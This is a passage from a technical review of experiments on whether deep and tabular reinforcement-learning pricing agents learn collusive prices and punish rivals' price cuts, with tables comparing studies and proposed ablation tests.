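Deng and colleagues' finding that DQNs price competitively also conflicts with earlier work. In 2021, Hettich published the first DQN result in Calvano and colleagues' market, which showed that DQNs reached collusive prices faster than tabular Q-learning. According to Banerjee, when Hettich forced one seller to cut its price to the Nash level, the other retaliated.

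Banerjee's own DQN sellers, trained in the logit market with the usual 15 prices, charged an average of 1.646 over 100 runs, which is 38 percent of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. This percentage isn't comparable with Δ, which measures profit, because profit rises quickly when both prices first move above the Nash level. If both sellers always charged 1.646, Δ would be about 0.57, close to the score of Deng and colleagues' tabular learners.

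These networks don't see raw prices. Banerjee sorts the last eight periods into 375 situations, defined by:

- the seller's own price level (five categories),
- the rival's price level (five),
- the direction and size of the rival's recent price movement (five),
- how long that movement has lasted (three).

The network has one input for each of the 375 situations, and these inputs identify only the current situation. They don't indicate which situations are similar, so the network can't generalise from nearby prices as Frick's network can. Its later layers still use the same weights for every situation, so it falls somewhere between a table and an ordinary network.

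Banerjee changed the rival's price for five periods and recorded the trained seller's response, measured here in steps of the price grid:

| Change in the rival's price | Seller's response by the end |
|---|---|
| Up 2 steps | Up 1.27 |
| Up 3 steps | Up 0.84 |
| Down 2 steps | Down 0.73 |
| Down 3 steps | Down 0.94 |

The deep-learning sellers punished a rival's price cuts and followed its price rises, unlike the tabular sellers that cut their prices after either. Banerjee presents this as what a sensible colluder would do.

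But the design produces much of this pattern. A seller chooses one of six offsets from the rival's last price: four, three or one steps below it, the same price, or one or three steps above it. A seller that always chose the same offset would follow the rival up and down step for step, without learning anything about punishment. Two sellers that always matched would behave like two tit-for-tat players. The trained sellers responded less than step for step, so learning weakened the built-in response. Repeating the test with sellers that choose absolute prices would show whether sellers still respond differently to cuts and rises.

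The deterrent effect still holds within this design. Starting from high prices, Banerjee forced one seller to cut its price by three steps. Over 800 such tests, the cut gained 0.042 in discounted profit at once but lost 0.288 later, for a net loss of 0.246. However, Banerjee chose the starting prices, and the sellers might not have maintained them on their own.

Banerjee also tested a market with an "order book". If a seller undercuts its rival deeply enough, this rule guarantees it half of all demand at its chosen price for five periods, so later price cuts by the rival hurt it less. New sellers trained under the rule charged 1.565 on average, 47 percent of the way from the original price down to the Nash price. They couldn't observe the rule directly, and only 10 of the 100 evaluation runs triggered it, so it mainly affected what the sellers learned in training. The lower prices are what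 one would expect if punishment had supported the high ones. But the rule also raised the immediate gain from undercutting, from 0.042 to 0.153, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of weaker punishment.

### Markets with a known end

Friedrich and colleagues put deep learners in a market where, in theory, cooperation should break down. Two airlines, each with a limited number of seats, sell tickets for one flight over 20 periods. Each sees the other's last price and remaining seats. In the last period nobody can punish a price cut, so both should compete. They then have no reason to keep prices high in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Competing throughout is the only equilibrium if the airlines remember nothing from earlier flights.

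Both algorithms nevertheless learned to charge more than the competitive price. The collusion index, which is similar to Δ but is lower when the sellers' profits are unequal, averaged 0.43 for PPO and 0.23 for DQN over 100 pairs each. PPO needed 1,000 flights, or 20,000 periods, while DQN trained for 50,000 flights, or 1,000,000 periods. PPO was faster and more collusive than DQN here, the reverse of their order in Deng and colleagues' logit market.

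The scale makes these effects look larger than they are. Limited seats raise the competitive price to about 1.69, because an airline gains little from attracting customers it can't serve. The gap between competitive and monopoly profit is therefore much smaller than in the usual logit market. If both airlines earn the same, an index of 0.43 means profits about 5 percent above the competitive level, compared with about 22 percent in the usual market.

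Friedrich and colleagues report that DQN and PPO collude in different ways, which they relate to two possible routes to collusion. Sellers can signal by raising prices step by step within one episode, or learn over many episodes to charge high prices from the start. The DQN pairs showed the first route most clearly, raising prices gradually, holding them, and then undercutting each other shortly before departure. Without seat limits, their prices stayed flatter over the episode, which suggests that the second route also contributed.

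The late undercutting shows that the DQNs had learned only part of the strategy implied by backward induction, which is to compete in every period. Their cooperation was therefore a failure to find the best policy, not an equilibrium. Longer episodes led to more collusion, as one would expect if sellers need time to respond to a price cut.

The evidence for punishment is mixed. When the researchers forced one DQN seller to cut its price in period 1 or 9, both sellers reacted and soon returned to high prices. The deviating seller roughly broke even over the episode and its rival lost 0.2 percent, so the response canceled the gain from the cut without clearly making it a loss. Maps of the policies showed sellers pricing below the previous level after a rival's cut.

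### Staggered price changes and hidden prices

Murthy and Pandey (2026), in *Failure Modes of Deep Multi-Agent RL in Asynchronous Pricing*, asked what happens when sellers don't change prices at the same moment. They used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic method with replay. Its actor outputs a single price instead of a distribution, and it explores by adding random noise to that price. They used the usual logit market, with costs and quality both lowered by 1, which leaves profits unchanged.

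| Timing | Position between Nash and monopoly price |
|---|---|
| Both change prices together | 0.69 |
| Each changes at random times | 0.36 |
| Random times, rival's price seen 1 time unit late | 0.28 |
| Random times, rival's price seen 2 time units late | 0.30 |

Each result averages five runs. Murthy and Pandey compute their Δ from prices, not profits. If both sellers always charged the average price, a price-based Δ of 0.69 would correspond to a profit-based Δ of about 0.88, and 0.36 to about 0.54.

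The sellers with random timing also had less practice, because they each made about 60 decisions per episode, compared with 120 when prices changed together, and all conditions lasted 300 episodes. The difference in practice doesn't seem to explain the drop, since doubling the rate of random price changes equalized the number of decisions and still gave only 0.40.

Murthy and Pandey interpret the steady climb to a high price as a sign of learned reward and punishment, which staggered timing then disrupts, but they did not run a deviation test to check this. In their fastest setting, with five random price changes per time unit, the critic's estimates diverged in two of the five runs, which ended far above the monopoly price with scores over 1.9. These learning failures raised the mean score to 1.03, which could be mistaken for perfect collusion.

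High prices can also appear where punishment is impossible. Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues (2024), in *By Fair Means or Foul*, trained groups of three or five DQN or PPO sellers, with five runs per setting. Prices ended above the competitive level throughout and often oscillated, even when sellers could see only their own price and cost. Such sellers can't punish a rival, so something else must explain those prices. The same limit applied to Eschenbaum and colleagues' tabular learners that saw only their own last price. Schlechtinger and colleagues suggest that sellers learn about their rivals through their own profits, but profits affect only the training updates, not what a trained policy observes.

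### The experiments side by side

The outcomes below are not all on the same scale. They are profit-based Δs unless otherwise noted, and Friedrich and colleagues' index uses a much narrower range of profits than the others. "Punishment tested" means the researchers forced a price cut and measured what followed.

| Study | Algorithm | Market | Training periods | Runs | Outcome | Punishment tested? |
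|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Table | Logit, 15 prices | 1,000,000 | 20 | 0.6 | No |
| Deng and colleagues | DQN | Logit, 15 prices | 100,000 | 20 | 0.1 | No |
| Deng and colleagues | PPO | Logit, 15 prices | 100,000 | 20 | 0 | No |
| Frick | SAC | Logit, continuous prices | 50,000 | 100 | 0.3 | Yes; 36% of cuts did not pay |
| Frick | PPO | Logit | About 5,000 | Not reported | Above 0.8 | Described as unconditional high pricing |
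| Banerjee | DQN, 375 situations | Logit, prices set relative to rival's | 1,000,000 | 100 | 38% of the price gap | Yes; cuts lost money on average |
| Friedrich and colleagues | DQN | 20-period episodes, limited seats | 1,000,000 | 100 | Index of 0.23 | Yes; cuts broke even |
| Friedrich and colleagues | PPO | 20-period episodes, limited seats | 20,000 | 100 | Index of 0.43 | Main tests cover DQN |
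| Murthy and Pandey | DDPG | Logit, continuous prices | 300 episodes | 5 | 69% of the price gap; 28–36% with random timing | No |
| Schlechtinger and colleagues | DQN and PPO | Three or five sellers | 3,650,000 | 5 per setting | Above competitive prices, often oscillating | No |

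## What comparisons across algorithms can show about the cause

Deep learners sometimes cooperate as tabular Q-learners do and sometimes compete. Comparing final results isn't enough to establish that the tabular mechanism carries over to the networks that cooperate, or that the networks that compete reveal tabular cooperation to be an artefact of a crude algorithm.

### From the same result to the same mechanism

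For Bertrand and colleagues' self-play DQN, the argument that the tabular mechanism carries over would go like this:

1. The DQN reaches the same outcome as the table, mutual cooperation.
2. It learns the same policy, Pavlov.
3. It gets there by the same steps.
4. Other causes would have led to a different result.
5. So the mechanism is the same.

Payoffs alone cannot identify a policy, and den Boer and colleagues' counterexample showed that even a deviation test can mislead. The DQN experiment's cooperation probabilities in the four situations are better evidence, and they show that the final policy was Pavlov.

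When two algorithms learn the same cooperative policy, that is weak evidence that they share a mechanism, because there are few such policies to learn. With one-round memory, the only symmetric equilibria are always defect, grim trigger and Pavlov. A single exploratory defection sends two grim-trigger players into mutual defection, where they stay until both happen to cooperate in the same round. A learner that keeps exploring and still cooperates with its copy is therefore probably playing Pavlov, whatever mechanism led it there. Barfuss and Meylahn's separate learners reached Pavlov with the help of noise, and in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) the most successful Q-learners in a simplified market also learned it.

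The DQN's policy changed in a different order from the table's, so it did not follow the theorem's sequence of policy changes. A falling estimate for defection may still have started the process.

Old payoffs in the replay memory, heavy early exploration and shared weights might each also lead to Pavlov, but nobody has tested this. A result favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. If, for illustration, the theorem's mechanism led to Pavlov in 90 percent of runs and old replay payoffs did so in 80 percent, five successes in five runs would favour the theorem's mechanism by only (0.9/0.8)⁵ ≈ 1.8 to 1. A more useful test would measure something that should differ depending on the cause, such as the Q-values at the end of pretraining.

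### From competing networks to a tabular artefact

The opposite argument is that the tables would also have competed if they had learned properly, because some deep learners compete, such as Deng and colleagues' DQN and PPO sellers in the logit market. This argument depends on the assumptions that the networks and the tables had comparable training and that the networks optimise better.

However, learning to compete doesn't show that an algorithm optimises better. In the g = 1.8 game, always defect and Pavlov are both equilibria at γ = 0.6. If both players use Pavlov, each is already giving its best reply, so an algorithm that learns it hasn't made a mistake. Deep learners also don't consistently compete, as the conflicting PPO results show.

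The word "artefact" also covers two different complaints, and a researcher can test both without a neural network. The first is that the final policies are not best replies, which the researcher can check by freezing one tabular policy and computing the best reply to it. The second is that the learner reached an equilibrium through a quirk of its updates, which the researcher can test only by changing the quirk.

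Pai and colleagues conclude that instability or optimisation artefacts typically explain how deep learners behave in pricing games. Of the nine studies in their summary table, only two used DQN or PPO, and only one of those forced a deviation. That is too little evidence to show that deep learners don't punish, but it does support their narrower point that researchers should test for punishment before calling high prices collusion.

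### Six changes at once

Replacing a table with a complete deep-learning algorithm usually changes at least six things.

| Component | Example of a difference | How it could affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | The latest round, or random batches of stored rounds | Payoffs earned against an earlier partner keep influencing the estimates |
| Exploration | A fixed ε, a fading ε, or sampling from a random policy | It corrects outdated estimates but also disrupts cooperation |
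| Training length | 1,000,000 periods for tables and 100,000 for networks (Deng and colleagues) | Prices may rise only after a long competitive phase |
| Discounting | γ = 0.6 for the table and 0.8 for the DQN (Bertrand and colleagues) | The same punishment deters more at a higher γ |
| State description | Exact last prices, or 375 categories (Banerjee) | It limits which responses a policy can contain |
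| Parameter sharing | Separate entries, or shared weights | One update can move the estimates for other actions |

If each of the six components has a tabular and a deep version, there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and swapping whole algorithms compares only two of them. The combined effect of several components may also differ from the sum of their separate effects. For example, a long replay memory can preserve payoffs from pretraining only if the learner was pretrained.

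The cause of cooperation is easier to identify when a comparison changes fewer things. Barfuss and Meylahn compared learning with and without sampling noise while keeping the game and the learning rule the same, so they could attribute much of the cooperation to the noise.

### Updating one price or all of them

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, changed which estimates a seller updates after each round. An "asynchronous" seller updates only the estimate for the price it charged. A "synchronous" seller also works out what every other price would have earned against the rival's price, and updates all of them. (The terms have nothing to do with when sellers change their prices, although Pai and colleagues' table lists them that way.)

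The two sellers offered identical goods at a unit cost of 2. Buyers bought one unit in total from the cheaper seller if its price was at most 10. Sellers without memory started with random profit estimates between 10 and 20, above the highest possible profit of 8. Sellers with memory and a discount factor of 0.95 started between 200 and 210, above the highest possible discounted total of 160. Both kinds of seller therefore kept trying new prices until their estimates came down. The table gives median final prices over 100 runs.

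| Sellers | Update only the price charged | Update every price |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, value only current profit | 8.34 | 2.13 |
| One-round memory, discount factor 0.95 | 10 | 6.25 |

The highest Nash price was 2.13 in the first row and about 2.5 in the second, which used a coarser price grid. Sellers that had no memory and updated every price reached the Nash price in all 100 runs, after about 105 periods.

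To see how the asynchronous sellers get stuck, suppose both charge 8.34. They split the sale, so each earns (8.34 − 2)/2 = 3.17. A seller that undercut by one step would earn about 6.24, but its estimate for that lower price may come from rounds in which its rival charged even less and it sold nothing. Once both sellers' estimates for every other price are below 3.17, neither tries another price.

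Updating the value estimate for every price doesn't bring patient sellers down to the Nash price. A synchronous seller can calculate what undercutting would have earned in the current round, but not what would have followed, because it never reaches the situation after the cut. Its estimate for that situation stays where earlier training left it. If that estimate is low, undercutting looks unprofitable, and the policy can resemble a trigger strategy even though no experience of punishment shaped it. The Pavlov learner in self-play without exploration has the same kind of leftover punishments.

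Asker and colleagues also tested asynchronous sellers that had a memory but still valued only current profit. These sellers' median price was 8.75, compared with 10 for patient sellers. Asker and colleagues infer that much of the increase above the Nash price would exist without anything like punishment. The inference is reasonable for these sellers, but it doesn't show that the same cause accounts for the same share of the increase when sellers are patient, because two causes can each be enough to keep prices high.

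The comparison doesn't quite isolate one component, because a synchronous seller also needs to know the demand formula and the rival's price. Calvano and colleagues raise this objection, noting that such sellers no longer learn without guidance. A third version partly answers it by telling sellers only that demand does not rise with price, which they used to correct estimates that were clearly too high or too low. Without memory, these sellers' prices ended between 2.03 and 3.84, so even this limited information was enough to remove most of the effect.

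Calvano and colleagues instead blame the optimistic starting values, because their memoryless sellers priced competitively when exploring at random. Asker and colleagues had found random exploration less effective, with a median price of 4.15 even at the highest rate they tried. The two findings are compatible. Asker and colleagues added random exploration to optimistic starting values, and their sellers tried some of the 100 prices only 48 times. Calvano and colleagues removed the optimistic values, and their schedule implies about 2,500 random choices among 15 prices, or about 167 per price. When they combined optimistic values with random exploration, more random exploration brought prices closer to cost.

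The high prices of memoryless sellers depended on both the optimistic start and not updating every estimate. Prices fell to the competitive level when sellers updated every estimate, and also when random exploration replaced the optimistic start, so it makes little sense to single out either feature as the real cause.

Updating both actions would also disrupt the exploration-free path to Pavlov in the prisoner's dilemma. The hand-traced run starts with values of 7.25 for defecting and 7.05 for cooperating. If the learner also updates the move it did not make, given its partner's move, the estimate for cooperating after DD also falls, and the copies first cooperate in round 13 instead of round 4. The learner can then calculate that defecting would have earned 3.8. After one more round of mutual cooperation, its estimates after DD are 6.72 for defecting and 6.69 for cooperating, so it goes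 back to defecting after DD.

When a network updates its estimate for the action it took, its shared weights also change the estimates for other actions. These changes are not based on what those actions would have earned, so they may be in the wrong direction. Asker and colleagues' result is therefore a reason to test parameter sharing separately, but it does not imply that networks will compete.

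### Exploration and simultaneous experiments

Abada and Lambin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied simple learning programs that operate batteries, buying and selling stored electricity. The programs quickly reached decisions that looked collusive, and Abada and Lambin argue that imperfect exploration could be responsible.

*Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) varied exploration directly. Its tabular Q-learners had one-round memory and chose how much to sell rather than what price to charge. Exploration declined during training to a final rate of 0.1, 1 or 10 percent. Sellers that explored more cooperated less.

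This result has two possible explanations. One is that exploration corrects outdated estimates, which would end any cooperation that depended on them. The other is that exploration accidentally interrupts cooperation, which makes genuine punishment strategies harder to sustain. To separate the two, a researcher could have sellers explore a lot early in training, lower the exploration rate, let them continue learning, and then freeze their policies and compute best replies to them. More exploration does not always reduce cooperation. When Kasberger and colleagues added exploration that later faded, cooperation increased in some versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

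Abada and colleagues also show in theory that learners do not end up cooperating if exploration stays constant, but the learners in their model have no memory, so they cannot punish. In response to the exploration critique, Meylahn and Schäfer study learners that have one-round memory and never stop exploring. These learners can still spend most of their time on cooperative policies. Fading exploration is therefore not necessary for cooperation, though it may still explain cooperation in some experiments.

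In the second half of their study, Abada and colleagues replaced Q-learning with three other methods: a basic policy-gradient method called REINFORCE, the memoryless Exp3, and an actor-critic method with 256 hidden units in each network. Cooperation disappeared. They suggest that sophistication limits cooperation, but add that it may have disappeared because all three methods adjust policies directly. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Exp3 is also an odd example of a sophisticated algorithm, since without memory it cannot respond to a rival.

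Lambin (2024), in *Less than meets the eye*, argues that learners can settle on high prices because they are slow to correct outdated estimates. They form their first estimates while their partners are also experimenting. When all the learners begin to explore less at the same time, these estimates no longer fit how the partners behave, and the learners can miss profitable deviations. In Lambin's view, the apparent punishment comes from the same learning process and does not keep prices high.

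After training against a random opponent, Bertrand and colleagues' learner abandons the always-defect strategy in a similar way, because its estimate of the value of cooperating is out of date. Their theorem and Lambin's critique therefore describe much the same first step, but Bertrand and colleagues present it as a route to collusion, while Lambin presents it as a reason to doubt that the result is collusion.

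If Lambin is right, the timing of exploration should matter. Suppose one player explores while its partner keeps defecting. At γ = 0, the exploring player's estimates approach 2 for defecting and 1.8 for cooperating, so defecting remains its greedy action. An experiment could test this by giving both players the same total exploration, either at the same time or in turns. Abada and Lambin report that making the programs learn separately can restore competition in their battery market, as this account would predict.

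Lambin's main evidence against genuine collusion is that a memoryless version of the 2020 pricing experiment also produces high prices, but Calvano and colleagues had found the opposite. The amount of exploration might explain the conflict. A memoryless seller has 15 estimates to learn instead of 3,375, so the same exploration schedule gives each estimate 225 times as many random tries. A second control would shorten the schedule so that each estimate gets as many random tries as it does for sellers with memory. Running memoryless sellers on both schedules would show whether the conflicting results come from the sellers themselves or from the exploration settings.

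Even if memoryless sellers price high, punishment could still matter for sellers with memory. To show that it doesn't, researchers would have to remove the punishment from trained policies, let the sellers continue learning, and find that prices stay high.

### One step at a time from table to DQN

A better comparison would start from the self-play table and add the parts of the DQN one by one. Each step below keeps the changes made before it.

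| Step | Change | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None: γ = 0.6, ε = 0.01, latest round only | Baseline |
| 1 | Raise γ to 0.8 | Discounting |
| 2 | Let exploration fall from 0.5 to 0.01 | Exploration schedule |
| 3 | Update the table from random batches of stored rounds | Replay |
| 4 | Take future values from a copy of the table that lags behind | Target network |
| 5 | Replace the table with a network that has one input per situation and no hidden layer | Nothing; this checks the code |
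| 6 | Add a hidden layer of 32 units | Shared weights |
| 7 | Use the two last moves as inputs | State description |
| 8 | Give each player its own network | Self-play |

Step 5 is a useful check on the program. Its network is equivalent to a table, with one weight for each entry, so with the same batches, error measure and step size it should reproduce step 4 exactly. If it doesn't, the program contains an unintended difference.

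The table should start with the Q-values that full training against a random opponent would give at the same γ. From step 6 onward, the researcher should fit the network to those same values before self-play begins, because unfinished pretraining could leave the network's values much lower. For every run, the researcher should record all eight Q-values, the order in which the policy changed, and the result of a deviation test at the end.

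The order of the steps could affect the answer, because replay might matter for a table but not for a network, or the reverse. Starting from the full DQN and removing one part at a time would reveal such interactions. Doing 20 runs of each of the four network versions would take a manageable 240 hours or so on one graphics processor, at the three hours per run that Bertrand and colleagues reported.

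### Raising the temptation payoff

A change to the game can also separate explanations that predict the same result in the original one. Suppose the temptation payoff rises from 3.8 to 5 while the other payoffs stay at 3.6, 2 and 1.8. Mutual cooperation is still better than taking turns exploiting each other, which brings the pair 6.8 a round instead of 7.2. But Pavlov is now an equilibrium only if

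γ > (5 − 3.6) / (3.6 − 2) = 0.875.

At γ = 0.6, a player who defects against Pavlov gains 1.4 immediately and loses 0.96 when punished, for a net gain of 0.44. Cooperation is still possible in principle, because grim trigger is an equilibrium whenever γ is above about 0.47.

The higher temptation payoff would not affect the exploration-free self-play learner if it started from the same table, because that payoff never enters its updates. It would make the same moves and still reach Pavlov after nine rounds. If the designer instead trained a new table against a random opponent, the higher payoff would change the starting values to 8.75 and 7.95, and the learner would reach Pavlov after 18 rounds.

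Exploration lets the learner discover that defecting yields a higher return, but cooperation could remain frequent in self-play even though Pavlov is no longer an equilibrium. With ε = 0.01 and α = 0.1, it takes roughly 16 exploratory defections after CC, or about 1,600 rounds, for the estimate for defecting to overtake the one for cooperating. Both copies then defect and receive 2 instead of 5. That one update lowers the estimate for defecting by about 0.16, which is enough to restore Pavlov.

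With separate learners, the first one to switch gets 5 while its partner is still cooperating, which reinforces the switch.

| Learners | Temptation payoff of 3.8 | Temptation payoff of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play without exploration | Pavlov after nine rounds | Pavlov after nine rounds |
| Self-play with rare exploration | Defecting after CC looks clearly worse | The two estimates after CC keep crossing, but cooperation may stay frequent |
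| Separate learners with rare exploration | Pavlov can last | Pavlov should break down |

The same test would work for DQNs. If a self-play DQN still cooperated at the higher payoff, its cooperation would not depend on punishment making defection worse than cooperating. If two separate DQNs played Pavlov at 3.8 but abandoned it at 5, that would be good evidence that they respond to the incentive to defect. Lowering the DQN's γ from 0.8 to 0.6 would make the test more reliable. Pavlov fails at both values, but at 0.8 the net gain from defecting is only 0.12, which a network could easily fail to learn.

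### How much a few runs can show

Suppose all five of Bertrand and colleagues' DQN runs ended in Pavlov. If the true success rate is p, the chance of five successes in five is p⁵. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a one-sided 95 percent lower bound on p:

| Successes | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 55% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |

So five perfect runs are compatible with a method that fails almost half the time. The bound also applies only to the settings used, because running new random seeds doesn't test a different γ or a smaller memory.

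Comparing two versions of an algorithm takes more runs than testing one. If the full DQN succeeds in all five of its runs, a version without replay must fail in at least four of five for a one-sided exact test to detect a difference at the 5 percent level. With 20 runs of each, five failures would be enough if the full DQN still succeeded every time. Five runs per version would therefore be too few to detect most plausible effects of a single component.

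### What general proofs add

A proof can cover many learning rules at once, whereas experiments have to test each one. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove a version of the folk theorem, which describes the payoffs that patient players can sustain in a repeated game. Their version covers Q-learning and a family of rules that includes gradient learning and replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution. If the players are patient enough and remember enough rounds, these learners can converge to an equilibrium with payoffs close to any feasible payoffs that give each player more than it can guarantee itself.

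This weakens the claim that only a peculiarity of Q-learning can sustain cooperation. But the theorem also covers nearly every other outcome. In the g = 1.8 game, a player can guarantee itself 2 by always defecting, so the theorem applies to average payoffs of 2.1 each as well as 3.6 each. It therefore cannot be used to predict which outcome a pair of learners will reach.

Askenazi-Golan and colleagues write that standard algorithms are "prone to discover" such equilibria, but they prove less than that. Their theorem for Q-learning shows that a learner will probably keep the equilibrium policy if its estimates start so close to the equilibrium values that its greedy policy is already that policy. Bertrand and colleagues' theorem addresses how learners get there from always defect, but only in self-play. The proofs also treat every table entry or policy as separate, so they don't apply directly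 to networks with shared weights.

Other proofs concern actor-critic learners. An earlier version of *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* gives conditions under which these learners learn a collusive scheme with positive, though possibly small, probability. The 2024 version (Possnig, 2024) shows that the policies they settle on correspond to the stable points of a differential equation. What the learners observe is important in determining which policies those are. A researcher who changes the state description along with the algorithm may therefore change which outcomes are stable, as well as how quickly the learners reach them.
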